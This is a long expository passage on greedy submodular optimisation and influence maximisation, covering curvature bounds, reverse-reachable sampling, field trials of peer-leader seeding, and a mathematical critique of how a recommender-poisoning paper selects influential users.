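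Maximum coverage is a special case of maximising a monotone submodular function, so no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent for the whole class. Bilmes describes a better guarantee for some functions in the class, based on their curvature, κ. This is the largest fraction of its stand-alone value that any candidate loses when everyone else is already in the group. The greedy guarantee is then (1 − e^(−κ))/κ. If nobody loses more than half of their value, the guarantee is at least 79 per cent, and it rises to 100 per cent as κ approaches 0, its value for an additive function. In the six-person example, A loses everything when B and C are present, so κ is 1 and the guarantee stays at 63 per cent.

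### Networks where influence runs both ways

The limit carries over from coverage to cascades through a network whose edges run only from sets to elements and transmit with probability 1. If those edges ran both ways, an element would activate every set that contains it, and those sets would activate all their other elements. The hard instance would then be trivial, because one seed would activate everything connected to it.

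*Influence Maximization in Undirected Networks* (Khanna and Lucier, 2014) showed that the unmodified greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e + c of the best spread, for some fixed c above 0, on every undirected network under the independent cascade model. The paper also proved that the problem is still APX-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than some fixed fraction, below 100 per cent, of the best spread.

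The improvement depends on the model of spread as well as on the network. Under the linear threshold model, the greedy algorithm does barely better than the general bound on some undirected networks when the budget is large. But Feige's limit doesn't automatically apply to this model, and Kempe and colleagues noted in their 2015 version that nobody had proved any limit on approximating the best spread under it.

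### Seeding a network of physicists

A company can't learn from a worst-case guarantee how well the algorithm will do on an ordinary network, or whether recruiting the people with the most friends would do as well. Kempe and colleagues tested both in 2003 on a network of 10,748 researchers in high-energy physics theory. Each paper that two researchers had written together added a link between them, and about 53,000 pairs were linked.

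Kempe and colleagues had no data on who actually influenced whom, so they assigned influence by simple rules:

- In the linear threshold model, a co-author's weight was the share of a researcher's links that led to that co-author.
- In the independent cascade model, each joint paper gave one chance of activation, with a probability of 1 per cent in one set of trials and 10 per cent in another.
- In a "weighted" cascade, a researcher with d links was open to activation through each of them with probability 1/d, so that people with many co-authors were not also the easiest to persuade.

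They compared greedy seeds with three baselines: the researchers with the most links, the most central researchers (those with the shortest average distance to everyone else), and researchers picked at random. They tested seed sets of 1 to 30 researchers and simulated each set 10,000 times.

In the threshold model, the greedy seeds activated about 18 per cent more people than the best-connected researchers and over 40 per cent more than the most central ones. The comparison was nearly the same in the weighted cascade model, though all the totals were about a quarter lower. The best-connected and most central people often belong to the same clusters, so recruiting all of them reaches many of the same people repeatedly.

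Overlap mattered most in the cascade with a 10 per cent chance per paper. A single well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network, which was very likely to include the other prominent researchers. Seeding by links or by centrality reached about 2,415 people with the first seed, and later seeds added almost nobody. With more than 12 seeds, even random selection did better than both, because some of its seeds were in places the first cascade hadn't reached. The greedy algorithm selected for such seeds from the second round on, and its total kept growing.

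With a 1 per cent chance of spreading, each seed activated only about three others on average, and random seeds performed closer to those chosen by the other methods than they had in the threshold model.

These margins compare the greedy algorithm with rules of thumb. Kempe and colleagues couldn't compute the best possible spread on a network this large, so they don't know how close the greedy seeds came to it. The greedy algorithm also had an advantage, since it chose its seeds using the same model that was used to score them. A company whose model of its customers was wrong might gain much less than 18 per cent. Kempe and colleagues wrote in 2015 that models of social influence still needed thorough validation.

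### When returns do not diminish

If f is monotone but not submodular, only line 2 of the proof fails, and it may fail by a little or a lot. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, found a way to measure how far it fails. They studied how to choose the k variables that together best predict another variable by linear regression, a common problem in statistics. The value of a set is R², the share of the target's variation that the chosen variables explain. R² never falls when a variable is added, but two variables can explain far more together than the sum of what each explains alone.

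Suppose an analyst wants to explain a firm's profit, which is revenue minus costs. Revenue and costs have the same variance and a correlation of 0.99. Each alone explains only 0.5 per cent of the variation in profit, because high revenue usually comes with high costs. Together they explain all of it. A third variable, related to revenue and costs only through profit, explains 2 per cent on its own. With a budget of two, the greedy algorithm picks the third variable first and then revenue or costs, and ends with an R² of about 2.5 per cent instead of 100.

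Das and Kempe's submodularity ratio, γ, compares separate gains with joint gains:

γ = min [Σ f(x | L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)].

The sum runs over the members x of S. The minimum is over every subset L of the greedy group and every set S of at most k candidates outside L, excluding pairs where the joint gain is zero. If f is submodular, the separate gains add up to at least the joint gain, so γ is 1. In the profit example, taking L as the empty set and S as revenue and costs gives (0.005 + 0.005)/1 = 0.01, so γ is at most 0.01.

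With γ in place of submodularity in line 2, the separate gains add up to at least γ times the joint gain. Some candidate therefore closes at least γ/k of the gap. After k rounds at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the gap is left, which is at most e^(−γ), so the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value.

| γ | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
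| 0.01 | 1% |

For small γ the guarantee is roughly γ, so it approaches 0 as γ does. In the reinforcing example with three recruits, γ is (4 + 3)/12 = 7/12, which guarantees 44 per cent, well below the 75 per cent the algorithm reached. In the version where B and C are worth 12,000 together, the guarantee is 0.06 per cent and the algorithm reached 0.075 per cent, so the bound is close to the actual result.

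High correlation between variables doesn't by itself make γ small. Earlier guarantees depended on how nearly redundant the variables were, as measured by the smallest eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, so they didn't account for greedy selection often working well on highly correlated data. Das and Kempe proved that γ is never below the relevant eigenvalue, and in their experiments on real and synthetic data it was much larger. γ is small in the profit example because profit depends on the difference between two variables that move together. If the target were revenue plus costs, either variable alone would explain 99.5 per cent of it, and the two would overlap instead of reinforcing each other.

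Correlation harms one-pass ranking more, which Das and Kempe call the Oblivious algorithm. Its guarantee is a version of γ divided by the largest eigenvalue for any k of the variables. That eigenvalue is 1 when the variables are uncorrelated and close to k when some k of them are near-copies of each other. Ranking would pick all the copies if they had the highest scores, while the greedy algorithm would pick one and then measure almost no gain from the rest.

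*Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) calls functions with γ safely above 0 weakly submodular, and extends the approach from linear regression to choosing variables for general concave objectives. Using the guarantee requires showing that γ is not too small, which is hard because its definition involves a minimum over a vast number of sets. Even the eigenvalue that Das and Kempe use as a lower bound is NP-hard to compute exactly, although they approximate it in some cases. When the task is to delete training data, a single pair of near-duplicates can push γ almost to 0.

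## Seeding in practice: computing time and field trials

The greedy algorithm needs at most nk evaluations of f, but on a social network even one exact evaluation is hard. Chen, Wang and Wang proved in 2010 that computing the exact expected spread σ of a single seed set in the cascade model is #P-hard. #P (read "sharp P") is the class of counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to find how many solutions exist, not just whether there is one. A fast method for a #P-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and therefore for every problem in NP, since a count above zero means a solution exists.

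Požar (2026), in *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization*, gives a short proof, developed with help from ChatGPT, that starts from another counting problem. Given two groups of people, left and right, with friendships only between the groups, it is #P-hard to count the sets of people that contain no two friends. The proof turns this into a question about spread by adding a seed s and a target t. The seed activates each person on the left with probability 1/2, people on the left always activate their friends on the right, and each person on the right activates t with probability 1/2.

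Each run of the cascade then gives a random set of people, made up of those on the left whom s activates and those on the right whose edge to t is live. The target t becomes active exactly when two people in this set are friends. With N people in the two groups, all 2^N sets are equally likely, so t stays inactive with probability I/2^N, where I is the number of sets in which no two people are friends. For example, if persons 1 and 2 on the left are both friends with person 3 on the right, five of the eight possible sets contain no pair of friends: the four without person 3, and the set containing only person 3. So t stays inactive with probability 5/8. Everyone else's chance of activation is easy to calculate, and subtracting those chances from the exact value of σ gives t's chance of activation, and therefore I.

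The greedy algorithm therefore has to estimate σ by simulation, which is slow. Choosing 30 seeds from the 10,748 physicists in Kempe and colleagues' experiment takes about 322,000 estimates of σ. At 10,000 simulations each, that is about 3.2 billion cascades, even though the network is fairly small.

In 2007 Leskovec and colleagues introduced CELF, also known as lazy evaluation. Since σ is submodular, a candidate's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. CELF sorts the candidates by their last computed gains and rescores the top one first. If its new gain is at least as large as the next candidate's old gain, no other candidate can do better, so CELF chooses it without rescoring the rest. If the values are exact, the result is the same as with plain greedy selection, apart from ties. The first round still has to score every candidate, and in bad cases later rounds have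 to rescore most of them.

### Sampling backwards

In *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012) work backwards from the people who might be influenced to those who could have influenced them. This method, which they compare to polling, avoids simulating each candidate's cascade separately.

1. Pick one person t at random from the whole network.
2. Toss the coin for every edge that leads to t. The people at the other end of the live edges could have activated t. Toss the coins for the edges that lead to them, and continue backwards until no new people turn up. Everyone found, including t, forms one reverse-reachable set.
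3. Repeat many times, with a new random person and new coins each time.
4. Choose the person who appears in the most sets, discard the sets that contain this person, and repeat until there are k seeds.

The last step is greedy selection for maximum coverage, where each candidate covers the samples they appear in. It leads to good seeds because of an identity that holds for every seed set S in a network of n people:

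σ(S) = n × Pr[a random reverse-reachable set contains a member of S].

The derivation starts with one fixed outcome X of all the coin flips. The set traced back from t contains a seed exactly when a path of live edges leads from some seed to t, that is, when t is one of the σ_X(S) people the seeds activate. Since t is equally likely to be any of the n people, this happens with probability σ_X(S)/n. Averaging over all outcomes gives σ(S)/n.

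We can check this on Ana's four-person network. A sample that starts from Ana always contains her. One that starts from Ben or Cleo contains her with probability 0.5, and one that starts from Dev contains her with probability 0.4375. The average of the four probabilities is about 0.609. Multiplying the exact average by the number of people gives 2.4375, the spread calculated earlier for Ana as the only seed.

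A backward sample gives information about every candidate, while a forward simulation gives information about only one seed set. The algorithm can also use the same backward samples in all k rounds. Large samples are slow to trace, but they turn up only when some people have wide influence, and fewer samples are then enough to estimate it, which partly offsets the extra time. Borgs and colleagues therefore stop sampling when the searches have taken a set total number of steps, rather than after a fixed number of samples.

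The number of samples still has to grow with the budget, k. Greedy selection picks a group that looks good in the samples, and with too few samples it could pick one whose estimate is high only by chance. To make this unlikely, the estimates must be accurate for every group of k people at once. There are roughly n^k such groups, and keeping the chance of a large error small across all of them takes a number of samples proportional to k.

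### Removing the budget from the running time

Borgs and colleagues claimed in the conference version of their paper that their algorithm's running time grew almost in proportion to the size of the network (n people plus m edges), regardless of the budget k. They later corrected the bound to k times as much. The corrected bound is still far below the one for greedy selection by simulation, which grows at least as fast as m × n × k.

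The correction was necessary because the algorithm's approximation ratio can fall to about k^(−1/4) for k seeds, ignoring logarithmic factors, if it is limited to the running time originally claimed, as Saeed Seddighin showed in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time*. With 10,000 seeds, that ratio is on the order of a tenth.

For a decade, researchers made reverse sampling faster in practice but couldn't in general remove the factor k, the number of seeds. Lakshmanan removed it in 2025 for cases where k times the permitted error ε is below 1, so an error of 0.1 allows at most nine seeds. In September 2026, Seddighin and Zhijie Zhang independently published algorithms that remove it for any k. Both algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e − ε times the best possible spread with high probability.

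Seddighin's algorithm works in phases. After it has chosen some seeds, it draws new samples only from those the current seeds miss, so every new sample helps with the remaining choices. Searches for such samples could waste a lot of time running into existing seeds, so the algorithm also limits how far a search may go.

In *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, Zhang (2026) gives a small part of the budget to random people before sampling starts. With a budget of 300 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm makes ten random draws, favouring people with many incoming edges because they take the longest to search through. Everyone drawn will be in the final seed set, so once a backward search reaches one of them, that sample is sure to be covered and the search can stop. Greedy selection fills the other 290 places using the samples that contain none of the reserved seeds.

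The random seeds may be poor, but they take up only a thirtieth of the budget, and Zhang proves that they lower the guarantee by at most that share. In return, long searches become rare. Suppose a search has already covered people who account for a tenth of the network's total search time. With ten random draws, the chance that it has met no reserved seed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. With 100 draws, it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. A larger budget requires more samples but also provides more reserved seeds, which shorten each search in about the same proportion, so the factor k cancels. However, the time bound gains an extra factor of 1/ε. Ignoring constants, at an error of 0.1 the new bound is lower only when the budget is above about ten.

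Seddighin and Zhang used AI differently. Seddighin says he developed all the algorithms and proofs himself and used GPT and Claude only to correct and polish a finished draft. Zhang developed his paper through repeated exchanges with GPT-6 Astra ultra, which helped generate and refine the algorithmic ideas and proofs and prepare the manuscript. He states that he verified the results and takes full responsibility for them. Each says he didn't know of the other's work, and Zhang credits Seddighin with the first such algorithm. Seddighin points out that he sent a draft to other researchers on 3 June 2026 and that GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. He writes that it is unclear whether the model had been trained on his ideas or generated its own.

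### A benchmark of fast methods

In November 2026 Požar compared 19 variants of existing and new methods for choosing seeds. The benchmark has 263 configurations, each combining a network, a rule for the edge probabilities and a budget. It covers four families of synthetic networks and nine real ones, with up to 2.4 million people, 30.6 million edges and 2,395 seeds. Požar scored each seed set by simulating 10,000 cascades.

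The new methods run faster because they replace σ with a formula that approximates the spread over a few steps, but they give up the 63 per cent guarantee. The derivative of this formula with respect to a person's chance of being a seed estimates that person's marginal gain. Reverse-mode differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all the derivatives in about the time it takes to evaluate the formula once. To save more time, the algorithm picks seeds in batches and rescores the candidates only between batches, a compromise between one-pass ranking and adaptive greedy selection. With a budget of 1,000 seeds, batching made a method called IPL 74 times faster at the median and reduced the spread by 0.05 per cent.

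Across all 263 configurations, IPL's median spread was 0.64 per cent below that of the best method that finished. IPL ran faster and achieved a larger spread than SKIM, an established sampling method, in 231 of them. DMP, which is slower than IPL, ran a median of 20 times faster than IMM, a reverse-sampling algorithm with a guarantee, and reached nearly the same spread on most networks. But IMM finished within the limits on samples and memory in only 125 configurations, so this comparison leaves out more than half of the benchmark.

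ALE, the simplest of the formulas, scores each person by adding up the weighted routes of up to three steps that lead out from them. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, so ranking people once and taking the top ones finds the exact maximum. This never took more than 0.71 seconds. ALE ignores overlap between seeds, yet its seeds spread further than those of two fast reverse-sampling methods in nearly four-fifths of the configurations where those methods finished. Part of the reason may be that Požar ran the sampling methods at fixed settings and didn't tune them to match ALE's quality.

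The shortcut did badly on some networks. In small-world networks, where most links join near neighbours on a ring, the two sampling methods beat ALE in 45 of 47 configurations under one of the two probability rules. The median margin was about 7 per cent, and the margin on a network of physics citations was about 12 per cent. Požar does not establish which networks an additive ranking works well on. All the edge probabilities were synthetic, and the benchmark included neither of the September algorithms.

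### What the guarantee is relative to

The guarantee of 63 per cent of the best possible spread applies to spread in the model, and it can fail completely if people behave differently from what the model assumes.

Suppose a company has ten seeds to place among ten separate groups of 20 people, and everyone within a group knows everyone else. The company assumes the cascade model with equal probabilities. Greedy selection then puts one seed in each group, which is optimal in the model because a second seed in the same group would overlap with the first. But if people in fact join only after two friends have joined, the ten seeds persuade nobody else and the total stays at 10. Two seeds in each of five groups would have brought in all 100 members of those groups, ten times as many.

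A field organisation usually doesn't know the influence probabilities, and often it doesn't know the network. Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention*, knew neither when they set out to choose peer leaders among homeless young people in a large US city, who would encourage their friends to use condoms and take regular HIV tests. Facebook couldn't supply the network, since some of the young people didn't use it and many who did weren't linked there to the people they met in person.

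The team built a system called CHANGE to deal with the missing information. Social workers first asked about 20 per cent of the participants who their contacts were. They chose half of these interviewees at random and the other half from the contacts that the first half named, because people whom others name tend to have more contacts than average. An algorithm then looked for seeds that would do well whatever the probability p of passing on information. For each value of p, it divided the expected spread from a seed set by the expected spread from the best set for that value, and it was designed to make the lowest of these ratios as high as possible.

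No fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum for this worst-case problem unless P = NP. CHANGE therefore solves an easier version, in which it may choose seed sets at random and only their average performance has to be good for every p. For that version, it guarantees (1 − 1/e)², or about 40 per cent, of the optimum. The team recruited in several rounds and recalculated after each, because they expected only about half of those invited to attend training.

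### The trial with homeless young people

Wilder and colleagues enrolled 713 young people at three drop-in centres. They compared CHANGE with the standard public health method of recruiting the people with the most contacts, and with an observation-only group. Each centre hosted all three arms, at least six months apart and with different participants, for a total of nine deployments. In the two active arms, about 15 per cent of participants trained for half a day as peer leaders and then had three months to talk to their friends. The standard method had the advantage of a full survey of the network.

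The outcomes were whether participants reported anal or vaginal sex without a condom in the previous month. The table gives the odds of each relative to the observed group, adjusted for earlier behaviour and demographics, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Anal sex without a condom | Vaginal sex without a condom |
|---|---|---|
| CHANGE | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.98) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.04) |
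| Most contacts | 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17) | 0.88 (0.62 to 1.23) |

Only the 31 per cent reduction in the first row is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The figures do not establish Wilder and colleagues' conclusion that CHANGE was substantially more effective than the standard method. They compare each method with observation alone, and the intervals for the two methods mostly overlap, so the standard method may have worked nearly as well. In the unadjusted averages, its participants also improved, though more slowly.

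The design limits the evidence further. The team could assign only whole groups to a method, so each method had three deployments, and anything unusual about one deployment would be hard to separate from the effect of the seeds. The outcomes were self-reported. A quarter of participants missed both follow-up surveys, and 42 per cent missed the one at three months, although those who dropped out had reported similar behaviour at the start to those who stayed. The trial also measured behaviour, while the algorithm maximised the number of people who receive information.

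There was no arm with randomly chosen peer leaders, so the trial can't show whether choosing carefully was worth the trouble.

### A few more seeds at random

Some economists doubt that finding the best seeds is usually worthwhile. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) ask how many extra seeds are needed for randomly chosen seeds to match the best possible ones. They prove that for the independent cascade model, across a broad range of random networks, either a few extra are enough or even the best seeds don't spread the information far.

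The 2018 draft of *Just a Few Seeds More* explains the idea with a star-shaped network, in which one central person knows everyone and the others know only that person. Each contact passes on information with probability 1/2. Seeding the centre informs about half the network. One random seed informs about a quarter on average, because it reaches the centre only half the time. But with six random seeds, the chance that at least one reaches the centre is 1 − (1/2)⁶, so they inform about 98 per cent as many people as seeding the centre does. Important people are easy to reach this way because they have many contacts.

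The proof compares random seeding with the choices of someone who knows in advance which conversations will succeed, so its result also holds against any real selection method. In simulations on social networks from Indian villages, 11 random seeds did nearly as well as 10 central ones. On networks of Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds did nearly as well as five central ones. Mapping a network is expensive by comparison. The draft cites an estimate of $190,000 and more than eight months for surveys in 120 Indian villages, or nearly $1,600 per village.

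Whether this settles the matter depends on how much money and effort each seed requires. Messaging one more person takes almost no money or effort, but each peer leader in the HIV trial needed a half-day training session, payment and weekly meetings.

The result also holds only for large cascades and only on average over random networks, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular network, as *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) points out. That paper examines how a planner can trade off the number of seeds against the number of interviews about the network, and finds that extra information helps less when there are more seeds. Sadler (2025), in *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, proposes a less demanding use of network data. The planner sorts people into broad categories, estimates how many others an average seed from each category would reach, and seeds the category with the highest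 estimate.

The argument depends above all on the cascade model, in which a single contact can be enough. Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledged in their draft that random seeding does poorly when people need several informed friends, since scattered seeds rarely share a friend. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) simulated that kind of spread. A greedy heuristic based on groups of people who tend to act alike achieved around 80 per cent of the best spread, while random seeds achieved about 50 per cent. The usual greedy guarantee also fails under these conditions, so careful selection may matter most where theory is least able to guarantee a good result.

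### Trials in villages

Field trials could show which model is more accurate, but their results so far conflict. Hsiao and Christakis list trials in which recruiting well-connected people improved the results and others in which it did no better than random choice, or did worse. A trial in some 200 villages in Malawi found signs that farmers needed more than one example before adopting a new technology, but hardly anyone other than the seeds adopted it.

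The largest recent trial, reported by Airoldi and Christakis (2024) in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, measured how many fewer seeds a better method needs, which is almost the same measure that Akbarpour and colleagues used. The trial covered 24,702 people in 176 villages in Honduras. Health workers gave selected households 22 months of education about the health of mothers and babies. The researchers chose these households at random in some villages, while in others they picked random households and then treated a random contact of each one, which favours well-connected households without mapping the network. The share of households treated varied by village, from none to all.

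Choosing contacts was measurably more efficient for 34 of the 117 outcomes, with an average saving of 7.4 per cent of a village's households, or about four of the 57 participating households in the average village. When the researchers counted only households that had received most of the visits, the method did better for 93 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.9 per cent, or fewer than two households. For the effect on untreated households alone, the average saving was about 1.5 per cent, or less than one household. The gains were larger when only 5 or 10 per cent of households received the programme. These averages fit the claim that a few extra random seeds can achieve the same effect, although the trial didn't test seeds chosen by an optimisation algorithm.

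Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, offer an explanation for why recruiting the best-connected people succeeds in some places and fails in others. They argue that this rule works less well the more a network's ties concentrate on those people, because their followers then have few ties to one another and can't reinforce a new habit among themselves. The effect should be strongest for behaviour that people adopt only after several contacts have done so. Hsiao and Christakis found support for this in simulations and in a reanalysis of an earlier trial with 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages, though 32 villages are few for comparing the shapes of networks.

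A more direct comparison is planned in northern Ghana. *Developing Effective Technology Dissemination Strategies through Farmer-to-Farmer Networks in Ghana* (Lee, 2026), a trial registered in February, will test four ways of choosing two farmers in each of 40 villages to spread better soil management methods. One of the four uses network theory.

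## Influential users in a recommender system

A recommender system learns from its users' ratings, so anyone who can add ratings can change what it recommends. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, studied an attacker who uses fake accounts to push one target item, such as an album or a restaurant, into as many people's recommendations as possible. The selection problem is to find the k real users, usually 400, whose removal would most change the target's predicted ratings, and the attack concentrates on them.

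Domingos and Richardson also started from a recommendation site, but they turned its ratings into a network of people who influence each other. Fang and colleagues work on the trained model itself, but they still borrow their theory from social networks. They state that the selection is NP-hard and that greedy selection reaches 63 per cent of the best value. The first claim is wrong for the function they define, although a different problem might be hard. The second is true but greatly understates how well greedy selection does.

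### Matrix factorisation

The recommender they attack uses matrix factorisation, which describes each user u by a short list of numbers x_u and each item i by a list y_i of the same length. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

r̂(u,i) = x_u · y_i.

For example, the first number might reflect comedy and the second action. A user with (2, 0.5) and a film with (1.5, 1) give a predicted rating of 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. In practice nobody assigns these meanings. Training looks for the numbers that minimise

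Σ (r(u,i) − x_u · y_i)² + λ (Σ |x_u|² + Σ |y_i|²).

The first sum runs over the ratings users have given. The second part is a penalty that keeps the numbers small, and λ sets its strength. The system then recommends to each user the N unrated items with the highest predictions. Fang and colleagues used lists of 64 numbers and recommended ten items to each user.

One user's ratings can affect predictions for everyone else. Her ratings help determine the numbers for the items she rated, which help determine the numbers for other users who rated those items, and so on.

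### Estimating the effect of one rating

The sure way to measure a rating's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for every rating in Fang and colleagues' Yelp data would take 504,713 retrainings. The influence function estimates these effects from a single trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it from robust statistics into modern machine learning.

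Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ) over n training points. We want to know how some output f(θ̂), such as a predicted rating, would change if we trained the model without the point z.

1. Give z a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). With ε = 0 this is the original model. With ε = −1/n the extra weight cancels z's share of the average, which removes z.
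2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives H θ′(0) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. Therefore θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
3. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂) as ε grows.
4. Follow this rate in a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n:

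change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The last factor measures z's contribution to the gradient of the training loss. The inverse Hessian converts that contribution into a change in the parameters, and the first gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the output.

Suppose a model predicts the average of five ratings, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4, which is 3. With the loss (θ − z)², H is 2 and the gradient for the rating of 1 is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. The estimated effect of deleting that rating is (1/5) × (1/2) × 4 = 0.4. The true effect is 0.5, since the other four ratings average 3.5. The linear estimate is too low because it ignores the increase in each remaining rating's weight after the deletion.

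The derivation assumes that H has an inverse, which it doesn't in matrix factorisation. Applying the same rotation to every user's and item's list changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so there are infinitely many equally good solutions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry of H.

In *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2018) estimated how much deleting a rating would change a prediction. To test the estimates, they deleted the rating with the largest estimated effect on each of 100 predictions and retrained the model. The estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.99 on Yelp and 0.98 on MovieLens, a film-rating dataset. They also reduced the computing time for one prediction from minutes to about a second by considering only ratings from the same user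 or of the same item.

Removing a single rating usually changes a prediction only slightly. In one example, the model predicted that a user would rate *The Lion King* 4.04. Deleting that user's most influential rating, a 3 for *A Close Shave*, would change the prediction by an estimated 0.036. A noticeable change usually requires removing many ratings together.

### From ratings to groups of users

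Fang and colleagues build a score for a group in three stages. Let Φ(u,j,o) be the influence-function estimate of how user o's predicted rating of the target would change if the system lost user u's rating of item j. The scores of a rating, a user and a set S are then

φ(u,j) = Σ |Φ(u,j,o)|, summed over all users o,

π(u) = Σ φ(u,j), summed over the items j that u rated,

F(S) = Σ π(u), summed over the users u in S.

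The selection problem is to find the k users with the largest F(S).

Because π sums absolute values, it can differ from the estimated effect of removing even a single user. Suppose that deleting one of her ratings would raise a prediction by 0.3 and deleting another would lower the same prediction by 0.3. The two ratings add 0.6 to her score, although the estimated effect of deleting both is zero. If Fang and colleagues had added up the estimates for the whole group before taking absolute values, different users' effects could cancel out and F would no longer be additive.

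### Sorting solves it exactly

As defined, F is additive, because a user contributes the same score, π(u), to any group regardless of who else is in it. The k users with the highest scores therefore form an optimal group. Computing the scores requires solving systems of linear equations, which takes polynomial time, and sorting Yelp's 11,534 users by score is fast. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time, so it is not NP-hard unless P = NP.

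Fang and colleagues cite Kempe and colleagues for the NP-hardness claim. The reduction from set cover in Kempe and colleagues' paper depends on overlap between seeds, which cannot occur in F, so the reduction doesn't apply to F.

Fang and colleagues then prove that F is monotone and submodular. Both properties hold because the scores are never negative and every additive function is submodular. But their proof starts from additivity, writing the difference between F for a set and F for a subset of it as the sum of the extra members' scores. They then add the same people to both sets. The difference shrinks only if some of those people already belonged to the larger set, because anyone outside both sets adds the same amount to each.

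The guarantee of 63 per cent of the optimum follows, but greedy selection reaches 100 per cent. Fang and colleagues describe their algorithm as recomputing the remaining users' influence after each choice, but the score it uses, π(u), doesn't depend on who has already been chosen. Recomputing the score gives the same numbers, so the algorithm is a one-pass ranking rather than an adaptive greedy selection.

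In *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021) also add up influence scores, but they treat the resulting problem as easy. They look for the smallest set of a user's own ratings whose removal would replace her top recommendation with a given alternative. They sort the ratings by estimated effect on the gap between the two items' scores and take them in order until their summed effects close it, which gives the smallest possible set under the additive estimate.

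### Two users who mask each other

What an analyst would really like to maximise is the set effect, the change after removing the users and retraining:

E(S) = Σ |r̂(o,t) without S − r̂(o,t) with everyone|, summed over all users o,

where t is the target item. Neither of Fang and colleagues' theorems is about E, which can behave very differently from F.

Suppose Ivy, Jon and Kim are the only people who have rated a film, on a ten-point scale. Ivy and Jon have the same taste, (2, 0), and both gave it 9. Kim's taste is (0, 1), and she gave it 4. To keep the arithmetic short, let their many other ratings fix these numbers, so that retraining changes only the film's own two numbers. With λ = 1, the minimum is at

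y₁ = (2 × 9 + 2 × 9) / (1 + 2² + 2²) = 36/9 = 4,

y₂ = (1 × 4) / (1 + 1²) = 4/2 = 2.

Lena, who hasn't seen the film, has taste (1, 1), so her predicted rating is 6. If Ivy is removed, y₁ is 18/5 = 3.6 and Lena's prediction falls by only 0.4, because the model still has a rating from Jon, who shares Ivy's taste. If both are removed, the data contain no evidence about y₁, so the penalty reduces it to zero and Lena's prediction falls by 4.

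| Users removed | Fall according to summed influence scores | Actual fall after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Jon | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Kim | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Ivy and Kim | 1.22 | 2.4 |
| Jon and Kim | 1.22 | 2.4 |
| Ivy and Jon | 0.44 | 4.0 |

With a budget of two, sorting the scores selects Kim and either Ivy or Jon, and removing that pair lowers the prediction by 2.4. Removing Ivy and Jon would have lowered it by 4. Replacing the estimates with exact single-user effects wouldn't help, because Kim still comes first. Refitting after each removal wouldn't help either, because adaptive greedy selection also starts with Kim, and removing Ivy or Jon next lowers the prediction by only another 0.4.

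The set effect here isn't submodular, because Jon's marginal gain grows when Ivy is removed. Removing him lowers the prediction by 0.4 while she is present and by 3.6 after she is gone. The 63 per cent guarantee doesn't hold for this reinforcing pattern.

An item with so few ratings isn't unusual. The Amazon Digital Music data in Fang and colleagues' experiments has 88,639 ratings of 15,442 items, or fewer than six per item on average. But a budget of 400 users is large enough to include everyone who rated a typical album, so the ranking could include both members of many such pairs and might lose much less than with a budget of two.

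If the summed score F(S) were within 10 per cent of the set effect E(S) for every group of k users, the group with the highest summed score would be guaranteed to have at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82 per cent, of the largest possible set effect. But for Ivy and Jon, the summed score is only a ninth of the set effect.

Proving that maximising E is NP-hard for matrix factorisation would require a separate reduction, which Fang and colleagues don't give. It would have to construct a set of ratings for which finding the best users to remove would also solve a known hard problem.

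### How accurate are summed scores?

The additivity is "a consequence of the first-order approximation", as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, and isn't a property of retraining. When they added a term for how pairs of training examples interact, their estimates followed the results of retraining substantially better on all six combinations of dataset and model they tried.

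Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the set effect is unlikely to be submodular, so even approximate solutions may be hard to find. They infer this because the first-order estimate is submodular only because it is linear, and the more accurate second-order estimate is generally not submodular.

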